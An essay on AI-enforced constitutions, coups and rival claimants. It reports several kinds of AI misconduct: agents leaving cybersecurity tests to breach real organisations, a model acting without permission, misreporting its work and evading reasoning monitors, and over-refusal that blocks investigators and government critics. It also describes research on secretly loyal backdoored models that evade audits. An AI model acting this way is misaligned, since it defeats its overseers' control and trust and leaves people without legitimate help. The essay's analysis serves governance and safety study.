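Dividing military AI into separate systems does little if one person commands them all. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. If a tenth of the force could be enough, there would have to be at least 11 commanders, each controlling less than a tenth. Each would also need the right to refuse illegal orders from the commander-in-chief, who in the United States is the president. American nuclear weapons show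 why that right matters. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

Divided forces can also fight each other. Sudan's ruler Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary force partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 the two forces removed him together, and in April 2023 they went to war with each other. AI forces with separate commanders would be less likely to repeat this if they all refused orders to attack one another, but whether they refused would again depend on how their developers had trained them.

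Governments could set many of these conditions when they buy AI. Forethought recommends buying military systems from multiple providers and using procurement contracts to require safeguards such as audits for secret loyalties. It also wants companies to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments. A legislature could refuse to pay for systems that don't meet the conditions, which would give it leverage even over a president who dislikes those conditions.

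That leverage is greatest before delivery. Once the army has its own copy of a model and engineers who can retrain it, the supplier can no longer withdraw the model and may only be able to sue for breach of contract. The contract would therefore have to specify who keeps the means to retrain the model, and ensure that the president cannot retrain it alone.

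## Whether present AI systems do what their designers intend

A contract can settle who may retrain an army's AI, but it cannot ensure that the training works. Suppose a president's term ends at noon, and a minute later the police AI is still keeping the election's winner out of the palace. It may have misread the constitution's emergency clause as extending his term. It may have recognised that his term was over but kept following his order from that morning to secure the building. Or somebody may have secretly trained it to side with him.

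The winner is locked out in every case, but the remedies differ. Clearer rules or better legal reasoning would correct a misreading, and better training might correct disobedience, but a hidden loyalty has to be found before anyone can correct it. The argument that AI would make rules more reliable holds only if all these failures are rare, while the argument that it would concentrate power can still hold if some of them are not. Hidden loyalty is one of the routes to power included in that second argument.

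### Models as judges

One well-known experiment supports the idea of AI officials who apply rules as written. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while legally irrelevant details had more effect on the judges. A likeable president might therefore have a better chance in a human court than in an AI one. But the experiment used a single case, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since.

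Models also tend to be more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied much less. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and slower to convict, but had the same psychological biases. A biased model used in every court would wrong all defendants in the same way, rather than just the one defendant a biased jury tries.

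*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' views of what is reasonable and found that the models' answers clustered tightly, often within the wide range of human answers. Uniform answers make a rule more predictable, which helps citizens coordinate, but they also hide disagreement. If half the country thinks "necessary measures" could include postponing an election, a human court might split, and the dissent would show everyone that the question was open. A court made up of copies of one model would be less likely to produce such a dissent.

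The answers may still depend on how the question is worded, as *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that models' legal interpretations are highly sensitive to phrasing. One official might ask whether the emergency clause lets the president "ensure continuity of government", and another whether it lets him "stay in office after losing an election". If the two questions produced different rulings, whoever chose the wording would have decided the case, and that could easily be someone on the president's staff.

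American judges have already asked chatbots such questions. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes there is one correct answer. A vague constitutional clause may not have one, though much of the criticism has concerned whether the model can find it.

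*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on harder legal work, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners warned that one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model marked the exams, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. This is a problem for Shulman's suggestion that models could cross-examine one another, at least where the dispute is about legal reasoning.

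Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Misreading is mainly a danger with vague clauses, since it takes little legal reasoning to tell that a term ends at noon. It is also a bigger problem for those who hope AI would make rules reliable than for a would-be dictator, because an AI has to interpret a constitution to carry it out, but to serve one man it mostly has to identify him and his wishes.

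### Refusing unlawful orders

Models usually refuse blunt requests to break the law. Hernandez Delgado describes a test in which researchers sent eight models 322 requests for help that would violate the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. She calls these refusals encouraging but fragile. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that such tests may not be enough, because real conflicts also contain grey zones where no order is openly illegal.

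*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well they kept to the laws of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on local devices, 31%. Models that were better at spotting the relevant legal constraint also complied better, so some violations probably came from misreading the situation.

A high refusal rate did not guarantee lawful behaviour. Gemini refused more scenarios than Claude (10.3% against 8.1%) but scored lower on those it answered. The commercial models also refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because of filters for sensitive topics rather than any assessment of whether the orders were lawful.

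Seizing power at home is a different problem, because many of the steps look like ordinary administration. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios such as mass surveillance and disinformation. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. He then asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five models complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database.

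The software test is closer to how a ministry would use AI, since officials are more likely to ask a model to fix a bug than to help set up a dictatorship. In Seoul, Colonel Kim turned the helicopters away because nobody would tell him what they were for, whereas the models in Hall's test could see the purpose of the work and did it anyway. However, other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings when he published the results.

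Training can apparently improve these results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses the scenarios to train and test its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than earlier versions. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post on Live in the Future, lists results for 20 models, copied from Hall's leaderboard in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91.3% of 103 requests, including most of those where the harm emerged over a series of coding tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 11.7%. These figures may be unreliable, because the post contradicts itself about another model. Anthropic's scores may also partly reflect practice on similar scenarios, which is why Hall wants to keep new ones secret.

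The lowest score matters more than the highest if a ruler can choose his supplier. A ruler who controls a model's deployment can also write its standing instructions. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction greatly increased authoritarian tendencies in models' responses, and that only two of 17 models were robust. Most refusal tests measure what a member of the public can get from a model, but a president would have far more control over it.

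*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on a wider range of requests, from displacing a superior at work to taking power from a whole society.

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| **Gain power without taking it from anyone** | 3.1% |
| **Make someone else lose power** | 14.5% |
| **Take power from someone else** | 23.6% |
| **Take power from an individual** | 13.8% |
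| **Take power from a society** | 41.3% |

Models should not refuse all of these requests, because none specified an illegal method and people can lawfully take power from others by winning a promotion or an election. The rise from 13.8% to 41.3% is still encouraging, because it suggests that models respond to how many people would lose power. But models that refused many of these requests also tended to refuse many control requests in which nobody's power changed, so much of the difference between models may come from general caution.

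When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab also roughly doubled. That could matter in an army where one AI passes orders to another. Martorell and colleagues sent each request as a single message and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models might behave differently when they can reason before answering.

Refusal can even help a usurper, if models refuse to help people resist him. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models usually discussed the reason for not following the rule, but still declined to help. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that ten models refused 34% of requests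 for material criticising governments or leaders in restrictive countries, compared with 14% in permissive ones. If the president stayed on after noon and banned criticism of himself, some of these models might help enforce the ban by refusing to help his critics.

Safeguards can also block people who are defending themselves. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Live in the Future, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. AI systems that enforced a constitution would need to help people defend it as reliably as they refused to help people attack it.

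### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. This was one of several cases that year in which AI went beyond what a laboratory had authorised.

| System | What it was supposed to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents, July** | Complete a cybersecurity test | Left the test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems |
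| **Anthropic models, disclosed in July** | Complete cybersecurity tests | Breached three real organisations |
| **An OpenAI research model, 20 September** | Train without internet access | Reached a public chatbot |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests** | Stay within the authorised task | Sometimes continued without permission and misreported its actions |

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the agents in the July incident were trying to complete their assignment. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so the people who set them up are partly to blame for those breaches. In all these cases, each agent pursued its task past a limit that its developers wanted it to respect, though none was trying to overthrow a government. The same failure would matter if a president told his police AI to secure a building.

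Agents might also lead one another to exceed a limit. A safeguard that requires two of three systems to approve an order loses much of its value if the systems can persuade one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for unintended communication between agents.

The September incident was smaller, and OpenAI's monitoring worked. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That response was fast for a laboratory, but a political crisis can unfold in the same time. In South Korea, about two and a half hours passed between President Yoon's declaration of martial law and the vote to end it.

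OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work. OpenAI shelved the release in late September. The company had also been trying to stop its models from giving up on difficult tasks, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety always involves a trade-off. A model that is better at getting past obstacles may also try to get past legal limits.

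This decision is evidence both for and against dependable AI. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model and gave up a planned release because of it. But the problem appeared in one of the world's leading laboratories, in a model newer than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released. Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within limits. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

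On 17 November OpenAI announced a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's August risk report and cites increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

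Disobedience of this kind is a problem for both arguments, because a ruler also needs forces that stay within his orders. But the agents in these cases generally kept to the task and ignored the limits on it. If a police force behaved the same way, it would be worse for the constitution than for the president, because the police would pursue the tasks he set while ignoring limits, many of them constitutional.

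### Searching for hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty might pass every test described so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small, openly available models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. They then tested whether auditors could detect the loyalty using several methods that rely only on a model's responses.

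The audits rarely detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew which politician to look for, though that knowledge helped. Without it, they had difficulty telling the altered models from normal ones. Checking the training data worked better and identified suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the data. As those examples became rarer, though, a larger share of the examples it flagged were harmless.

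The experiment used models far smaller than those a government would probably buy for its army, and it does not show that auditors with full access would fail. In an earlier and more encouraging exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. However, the objective was a general habit of exploiting flaws in how developers score answers, so auditors had more chances to notice it than they would have with a loyalty that appears only in a rare crisis.

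More tests of the same kind would probably not reveal a secret loyalty that an AI rarely acts on. If an AI passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those tests. But if it has a loyalty that appears in only one situation in a million, 300 random tests have about a 0.03% chance of revealing it. The tests also have to resemble real use closely enough that the AI does not behave differently during them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both behaviours would make a secret loyalty harder to find, though neither suggests that the model has one.

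The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit detects a disloyal model. Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with the army's AI, and the audit never flags a loyal model. If the audit detects 20% of disloyal models, a clean result lowers the legislature's estimate only to about 4%. If it detects 90%, the estimate falls to about 0.5%. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that audits based on responses alone are closer to the 20% case, at least for small models and narrow loyalties.

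Weak audits do more damage than any misread clause to the argument that AI would make rules more reliable, because citizens cannot safely rely on an enforcer whose loyalty nobody can check. They also strengthen the case that a small group could use AI to seize power, although a president with openly loyal AI forces could not be sure that his supplier had not tampered with them either. A government buying AI for its police would probably learn more from the supplier's training records than from questioning the finished model. It would need a contract that entitled it to those records, and it would have to trust that the supplier had handed over all of them.

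## Rival claimants and the AI systems that must choose between them

Even if an audit could prove that an army's AI was loyal only to the lawful president, the AI would still have to determine who that was. This is usually easy, because only one person claims the office. It becomes hard when two people have taken the oath, both cite the constitution, and both send orders to the same forces.

A *legitimate challenger* is a rival whose claim to office rests on the same rules as the incumbent's. The clearest example is the declared winner of an election whom the outgoing president won't allow to take office. The table compares her with three people who are easily mistaken for legitimate challengers.

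| | What they claim | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate challenger** | The office, now | The rules that gave the incumbent the office |
| **Usurper** | The office, now | Force, or rules of his own making |
| **Opposition leader** | A fair chance to win the office later | The rules for the next election |
| **Designated heir** | The office, once it falls vacant | A succession rule or the ruler's choice |

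An opposition leader becomes a legitimate challenger if she wins an election and the president stays on after his term. An heir has to wait for a vacancy, which creates the crown-prince problem. A usurper often poses as a legitimate challenger, for example by alleging fraud in the last election.

Under this definition, a challenger's legitimacy depends on the basis for her claim, so she can be legitimate and still be wrong. She may, for example, sincerely believe a vote count that later proves false. Both sides in a dispute can therefore have plausible claims.

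### How a challenger unites or divides a state

When a president loses an election and refuses to accept defeat, people who want to resist him need to agree both that he broke a rule and on whom to obey instead. A colonel who stops taking the president's orders has to take them from someone else, and a treasury official who freezes the president's accounts has to know who may access them. If the published result is clear, everyone can identify the same winner.

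A second claimant can divide the state if an election result is unclear. Suppose ten commanders each read the law for themselves and follow the claimant they think it favours. If the result is clear and each has a 95% chance of choosing the winner, the chance that at least three commanders end up on each side is about 1%. If the result is unclear and each has a 55% chance of choosing one claimant over the other, the chance of such a split is 87%.

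Human commanders choosing between rival claimants would split less often than if each decided independently, because they watch one another. Ten units commanded by copies of one AI model might never split. That could prevent a civil war, but all ten units would follow whichever claimant the model chose.

Some statistical evidence suggests that election results can set off coups. In *Cues to Coup Plotters* (2016), Tore Wig and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found that coups in dictatorships were more likely after elections that revealed the ruler's weakness, through a poor vote share or protests by the opposition. But weak rulers are likely to face coups anyway, and the study covers dictatorships, so it does not show how much danger a disputed count adds in a democracy.

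### What settled five disputes

In the American presidential election of 1876, both candidates had a plausible claim to victory. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, had 184 undisputed electoral votes and needed 185. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, had 165, and the other 20 were in dispute. Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina had each sent Congress rival sets of returns. The Constitution required Congress to count the votes but had no procedure for choosing between two sets. Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, so neither chamber could settle the matter alone.

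Congress created a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. Both parties expected the fifteenth member to be an independent justice, David Davis, but he declined after the Illinois legislature elected him to the Senate. A Republican justice took his place, and the commission gave Hayes all 20 votes by eight to seven. Many Democrats were furious, but enough of them let the count finish two days before the presidential term began. Historians still argue about how much Republican promises to the South persuaded them.

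Force settled two smaller disputes the same winter. Rival governors had taken the oath in Louisiana and South Carolina, and federal troops protected the Republican in each state. When Hayes withdrew the troops from the statehouses in April 1877, both Republican governments collapsed.

In December 2010, Côte d'Ivoire's electoral commission announced that Alassane Ouattara had beaten President Laurent Gbagbo with about 54% of the vote. The next day the Constitutional Council, headed by an ally of Gbagbo, threw out votes from parts of the north and declared Gbagbo the winner. Both men took the oath of office. The United Nations, which had a role in certifying the election under a peace agreement, backed Ouattara, and the regional central bank cut off Gbagbo's access to state funds. But Gbagbo kept control of much of the army, and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces, helped by French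 and UN troops, captured him in April 2011. In May the Constitutional Council proclaimed Ouattara president.

The Gambia's dispute was less evenly balanced. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 2016 to Adama Barrow and conceded on television, but rejected the result a week later. The Supreme Court had too few judges to hear his complaint. Two days before his term ended, he declared a state of emergency, and the legislature then extended his term by three months. Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. Troops from neighbouring countries crossed the border to support him, and Jammeh's army chief said his soldiers would not fight them. Jammeh flew into exile two days after Barrow's oath.

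In Venezuela, the challenger had foreign support but did not control the army. Nicolás Maduro began a new term in January 2019 after an election that the opposition and many foreign governments considered fraudulent. The constitution makes the head of the National Assembly acting president in some cases when the presidency is vacant. Juan Guaidó, who held that post, argued that the presidency was vacant because there had been no valid election, and more than 50 countries recognised him. But the supreme court and the military leadership sided with Maduro, and few soldiers joined Guaidó when he called for an uprising that April. In December 2022 the opposition's own lawmakers voted to end his interim government.

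Romania in 1944 shows what a lawful figure can do when much of the state is ready to turn against its ruler. King Michael had little practical power under the dictator Ion Antonescu, who was fighting on Germany's side. On 23 August the king dismissed him, had him arrested at the palace and announced on the radio that Romania was leaving the war. The king had a formal right to decide who held Antonescu's post, though he was not a rival for it himself. The blog post *Meta-Technicalities* argues that his order succeeded because it gave an existing resistance a signal to act together. That is plausible, but the Soviet army had just broken through the Romanian front, so officers also had strong reasons to change sides.

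The same post notes that if a British king tried to dismiss Parliament in ordinary times, people would ignore him. His formal powers do little harm because people act on them only in an emergency. An AI army that enforced those powers as written would obey him even in ordinary times.

### Where the authority to decide comes from

Americans accepted the commission's decision in 1877, but too few people in Côte d'Ivoire accepted the Constitutional Council's. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that law rests on this kind of acceptance. In "The Foundations of a Legal System", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) asks how to tell whether a county council's by-law is valid. It is valid if a minister's order authorised it. The order is valid if a statute allowed it, and the statute is valid because, in England, whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law.

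The questions end there, because no further rule makes the last one valid. Hart calls this last rule the *rule of recognition*, which officials use to identify all the others as law. He thinks asking whether it is valid makes no more sense than asking whether the metre bar in Paris, which defined the metre, was a metre long.

The rule of recognition exists only as long as officials use it, whereas a statute can remain valid even when everyone ignores it. For Hart, ordinary citizens need only obey the law, for whatever reason they like, but officials must treat the rule of recognition as a shared standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

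Officials can disagree about the rule itself. In the early 1950s, South Africa's courts struck down laws that the legislature claimed the power to pass. The legislature set up a special appeals court, which reversed those judgments. The ordinary courts then ruled the special court invalid. Hart points out that this could have gone on forever, although most legal business continued as usual. The government backed down, but later enlarged the senate until it had the votes to change the constitution by the proper procedure.

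Such disputes may have no correct answer in advance. In the next chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart writes that at the edges of the most fundamental rules a question may arise "to which there is no answer—only answers". A court that settles such a question may get its authority to do so only afterwards, when people accept its ruling; as Hart puts it, "all that succeeds is success". The Ivorian council's two rulings fit this description well, since a war decided that its ruling for Gbagbo would fail and its ruling for Ouattara would stand.

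Hart was writing about human officials, so applying his account to AI is an inference. But if the practice of officials determines what counts as law, and AI systems do the officials' work, then whoever sets the systems' behaviour may also set the rule of recognition. For example, an engineer who decides which oath the army's AI will recognise could settle who is president without a vote in any legislature.

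Using AI systems as officials could change how the rule develops. Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, explains that on Hart's account the rule is always customary, and officials change it gradually and accidentally while believing they are only applying it. AI officials could start with a practice that somebody deliberately designed. If they followed it exactly, it would change only when someone retrained them.

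Enforcement by AI would also make it harder to test whether people accept a ruling. After a human court makes a doubtful ruling, judges, soldiers and civil servants have time to go along with it or resist. If an AI army enforces the ruling within minutes, and nobody else is strong enough to resist, almost any ruling will succeed, so its success would be little evidence that people accepted it.

AI systems may not be officials in Hart's sense, though, because they may follow a rule without regarding it as a standard. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses how AI might adopt this "internal point of view". Kolt thinks this would be valuable because such an AI might respect the purpose of a law even when nobody could punish it. But he doubts that developers can yet produce this point of view reliably or distinguish it from mere compliance. If present systems only comply, the officials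 whose practice matters would be the few people who direct them, and the rule of recognition would depend on even fewer people.

*In Defense of Hart* describes the philosopher Scott Shapiro's argument that Hart's remarks on the rule of recognition are confused. Hart's theory also appears circular, because officials make the rule of recognition but it takes law to make someone an official. Philosophers have proposed ways out of the circle, but it causes practical trouble when two presidents each appoint a defence minister. Anyone who wants to consult the practice of officials must first decide which of the two ministers is an official.

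### Every setting favours someone

On AXRP, Davidson argued that AI should be loyal to the law, and Filan replied that the law is often unclear. Filan joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He added that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, so some good outcomes might not have happened if every force had obeyed the law.

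Davidson conceded much of this. He imagined California declaring independence illegally, with the support of its own AI systems and most Americans. If AI ran the army, the AI's designers would already have determined, perhaps without meaning to, whether the army would intervene. He told Filan that there is "no way to not give an answer". Today a constitutional crisis leads to a power struggle with a partly random outcome, but an automated army has to behave in some way, even if that means doing nothing.

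A designer who had the AI ask human commanders what to do would still be making a choice, since this would give the decision to whichever commanders the AI asked. Commanders with few human soldiers left to persuade would have far more power than the officers who faced Jammeh or Gbagbo.

Davidson suggested asking the AI to be wise and to weigh everyone's interests. He also suggested having it predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He added that condition so that the AI wouldn't follow judges who joined a coup. Filan thought that "good faith" would be hard to define. Davidson replied that AI, like people, can work with concepts that nobody has defined exactly. That is probably true in ordinary cases, but a president and his rival will disagree most about who is acting in good faith when the presidency is at stake.

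### One election under five policies

In a hypothetical election, the electoral commission declares that the challenger has beaten the president by 40,000 votes. The president alleges fraud in one province, and the constitutional court cancels that province's votes and declares him re-elected. The constitution lets the court order a new election but is unclear on whether it may name a winner. At noon on inauguration day, both candidates take the oath, the challenger in parliament and the president in the palace with 300 human bodyguards. Each orders the army's AI to remove the other.

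The right outcome depends on what really happened. If the court is corrupt and the votes are genuine, she is the rightful president. If the commission invented enough votes to change the result, the court is right and he is the rightful president. The table also includes a simpler case, in which the votes are genuine, an honest court confirms her victory and he refuses to leave.

| The AI's policy | Corrupt court (she should win) | Corrupt commission (he should win) | Honest court confirms her victory (she should win) |
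|---|---|---|---|
| **Obey the sitting commander** | He wins | He wins | He wins |
| **Obey the highest court** | He wins | He wins | She wins |
| **Predict a good-faith court** | She wins | He wins, if the AI detects the fraud | She wins |
| **Stand down** | He wins | He wins | He wins |
| **Let several systems decide separately** | The army may split | The army may split | She probably wins |

If an AI obeys the sitting commander, a president who loses an election can keep control of it by refusing to leave office. Designers could make the AI switch at noon on inauguration day to whoever an official register lists as the next president. That would fix the problem in the simplest case, but anyone able to alter the register could then choose whom the AI obeys. A president could order his staff to change the entry, or a usurper could bribe a clerk to do it.

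Having an AI obey the highest court works well while the court is honest, and it lets everyone know in advance who will decide. But a president who knows the rule has years to appoint friendly judges, and he needs only a bare majority. The court may also be unable to act, like the Gambian Supreme Court, or the legislature may set up a rival court, as in South Africa. The AI would then need another rule for deciding which court was the highest.

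Davidson's policy of predicting how a good-faith court would rule looks best in the table only because the table assumes that the AI predicts correctly. Suppose that an honest court always reaches the right result, and that the AI predicts that result 90% of the time. If one ruling in 50 is corrupt, obeying the court gives the wrong result 2% of the time, compared with 10% for relying on the prediction. If half are corrupt, obeying the court is wrong 50% of the time, and the prediction is still wrong only 10% of the time. The AI's prediction is therefore most useful where the court is least trustworthy, and a country with good courts might be better off without it.

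The policy would also let an AI overrule a real court. A president who controlled the training could teach the AI that no honest judge would ever rule against him. He might not even have to change the training if his staff supplied the evidence about the disputed province. As a compromise, the AI could obey the court unless it was almost certain that no honest judge could have ruled that way. It would then reject a crude ruling, such as one that gave the president another 20 years in office, but a corrupt court with good lawyers could still write an opinion plausible enough for the AI to accept.

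Prediction becomes circular if AI replaces the judges too. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains that people can predict courts because judges, like chess players, regard the rules as standards. Observers can expect a bishop to move diagonally for the same reason. A judge can't reach a decision by predicting it. If the army's AI predicts the court's decision, and the court is an AI that predicts what a court would decide, neither has any independent judgement to predict.

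If the army stands down in this dispute, the president wins because his 300 bodyguards are the only armed people at the palace, even though standing down sounds like the most neutral option. If the challenger had 1,000 armed supporters outside, she would probably win instead. A usurper with no real claim could also exploit the policy by forging results to create enough doubt to make the army stand down. The Gambian army stood aside in 2017 and the rightful winner took office, but a foreign force was already on its way to install him.

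Letting several systems decide separately comes closest to how human armies work. Uncertainty about which units will obey whom can encourage rivals to bargain, since neither can be sure of winning a fight. It can also lead them to fight, especially if each side thinks the systems will favour it. A president could make a fight more likely by testing the systems privately and putting the one most favourable to him in charge of the capital.

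The systems might also share flaws, since developers may build most legal AI agents on a few underlying models, as Kolt expects. *Pathways to Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a faction controlling systems the government depends on could use them in a contested succession without staging an open coup. It might only have to slow down the systems that served the other side.

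Keeping the policy secret would not solve these problems. If nobody outside the president's office knew how the AI would choose, only the president could prepare for its decision. A public policy at least lets the opposition see that the next appointment to the court, or the next contract for the register, may decide who commands the army. The opposition can then contest the appointment years before an election.

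A constitution can also reduce how often the AI has to choose. Under the Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution, the old president's term ends at noon on 20 January even if the winner of the election is still disputed. If neither a president nor a vice president has qualified by then, a federal statute makes the Speaker of the House next in line to act as president. An AI following the amendment could stop obeying the old president without knowing who had won. It would still have to decide whether anyone had qualified, and a president who claimed to have won a second term would insist that he had qualified.

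## Rules that become too hard to change

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, so that AI always recognised the lawful president and carried out the constitution exactly. AI would then carry out a bad constitution as reliably as a good one, and even a good one might stay in force long after it had stopped suiting the country. The extreme case is *lock-in*, in which an institution or a set of values has become extremely hard to change.

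The danger depends on whether the constitution, the kind of government or the amendment procedure stays fixed. Italy has had nearly 70 governments under the constitution that took effect in 1948. The same kind of government can also continue through many constitutions. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 by 2007, mostly under authoritarian rulers. An amendment procedure can outlast much of the text it is used to change. Norway has kept much the same procedure since 1814 and used it to make more than 300 amendments (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014, *Norway's Enduring Constitution*).

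AI that protected a government would keep whoever held office in power. If it protected only the amendment procedure, citizens could still change almost everything else. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says there is a good case for institutions that resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. The average one lasted 17 years. They estimate that half end within 18 years and that only 19% last 50.

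Flexible constitutions lasted much longer. The researchers estimated how easy each constitution was to amend by looking at its amendment procedure, such as how many bodies had to agree and by what majority. A constitution that was much easier to amend than average (by one standard deviation) had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was harder by the same amount.

Their explanation starts with a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. He changes the text if amendment is easy, but if it is hard he may discard the constitution, as Getúlio Vargas did in Brazil in 1937 when it barred his re-election. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Those constitutions survived without their bans on immediate re-election. A constitution's survival is therefore weak evidence that its limits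 have held.

*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), a later paper by two of the same researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that a country's habit of amending predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. An easy procedure may therefore not be enough to make a constitution flexible. The study doesn't test how long constitutions last, so flexibility may still help them last longer.

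A constitution can become harder to amend even when its amendment procedure stays the same. In *The Philosophy of Amendment*, Lepore (2024) judges that the US Constitution has been effectively unamendable since 1971, and blames political polarization and the rise of originalism, which ties the text to its original meaning. The only amendment ratified since then had been pending since 1789. Even if AI carried out the amendment procedure perfectly, that would not make the parties more willing to agree on an amendment.

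Many rigid constitutions now end because someone breaks them. If AI enforcement prevented that, they would survive without suiting the country any better. A constitution with a 4% risk of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI cut the annual risk to 0.4%, the constitution would have an even chance of lasting 173 years.

### Illegal changes that people later approved

Filan remarked on AXRP that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, as part of a wider worry that countries can be too stable. Britain recognised the new country in 1783, and few people now wish the colonists had obeyed.

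The Americans then broke the rules of their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required every state legislature to approve any change. The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 declared that its new constitution would take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. When George Washington became president in April 1789, North Carolina and Rhode Island had not done so. An AI army enforcing the Articles would not have recognised him as president.

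Davidson replied that nobody should make today's laws permanent, and that people would need a way to change them collectively. He had previously thought that AI could protect the law in a nuanced way that left enough room for change, perhaps including a legitimate way for a state to leave. But he told Filan that even a nuanced version might lock in too much. He had not thought much about how often lawbreaking had done good, or whether it would continue to do so in mature democracies.

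His first answer works only where people can actually use the lawful route. In 1860, 15 of the 33 American states allowed slavery. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 15 states can block one unless there are at least 60 in total, and even today there are only 50. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war had broken the slave states' resistance. Until then, an AI police force that followed federal law would have caught people who escaped slavery and returned them to their owners.

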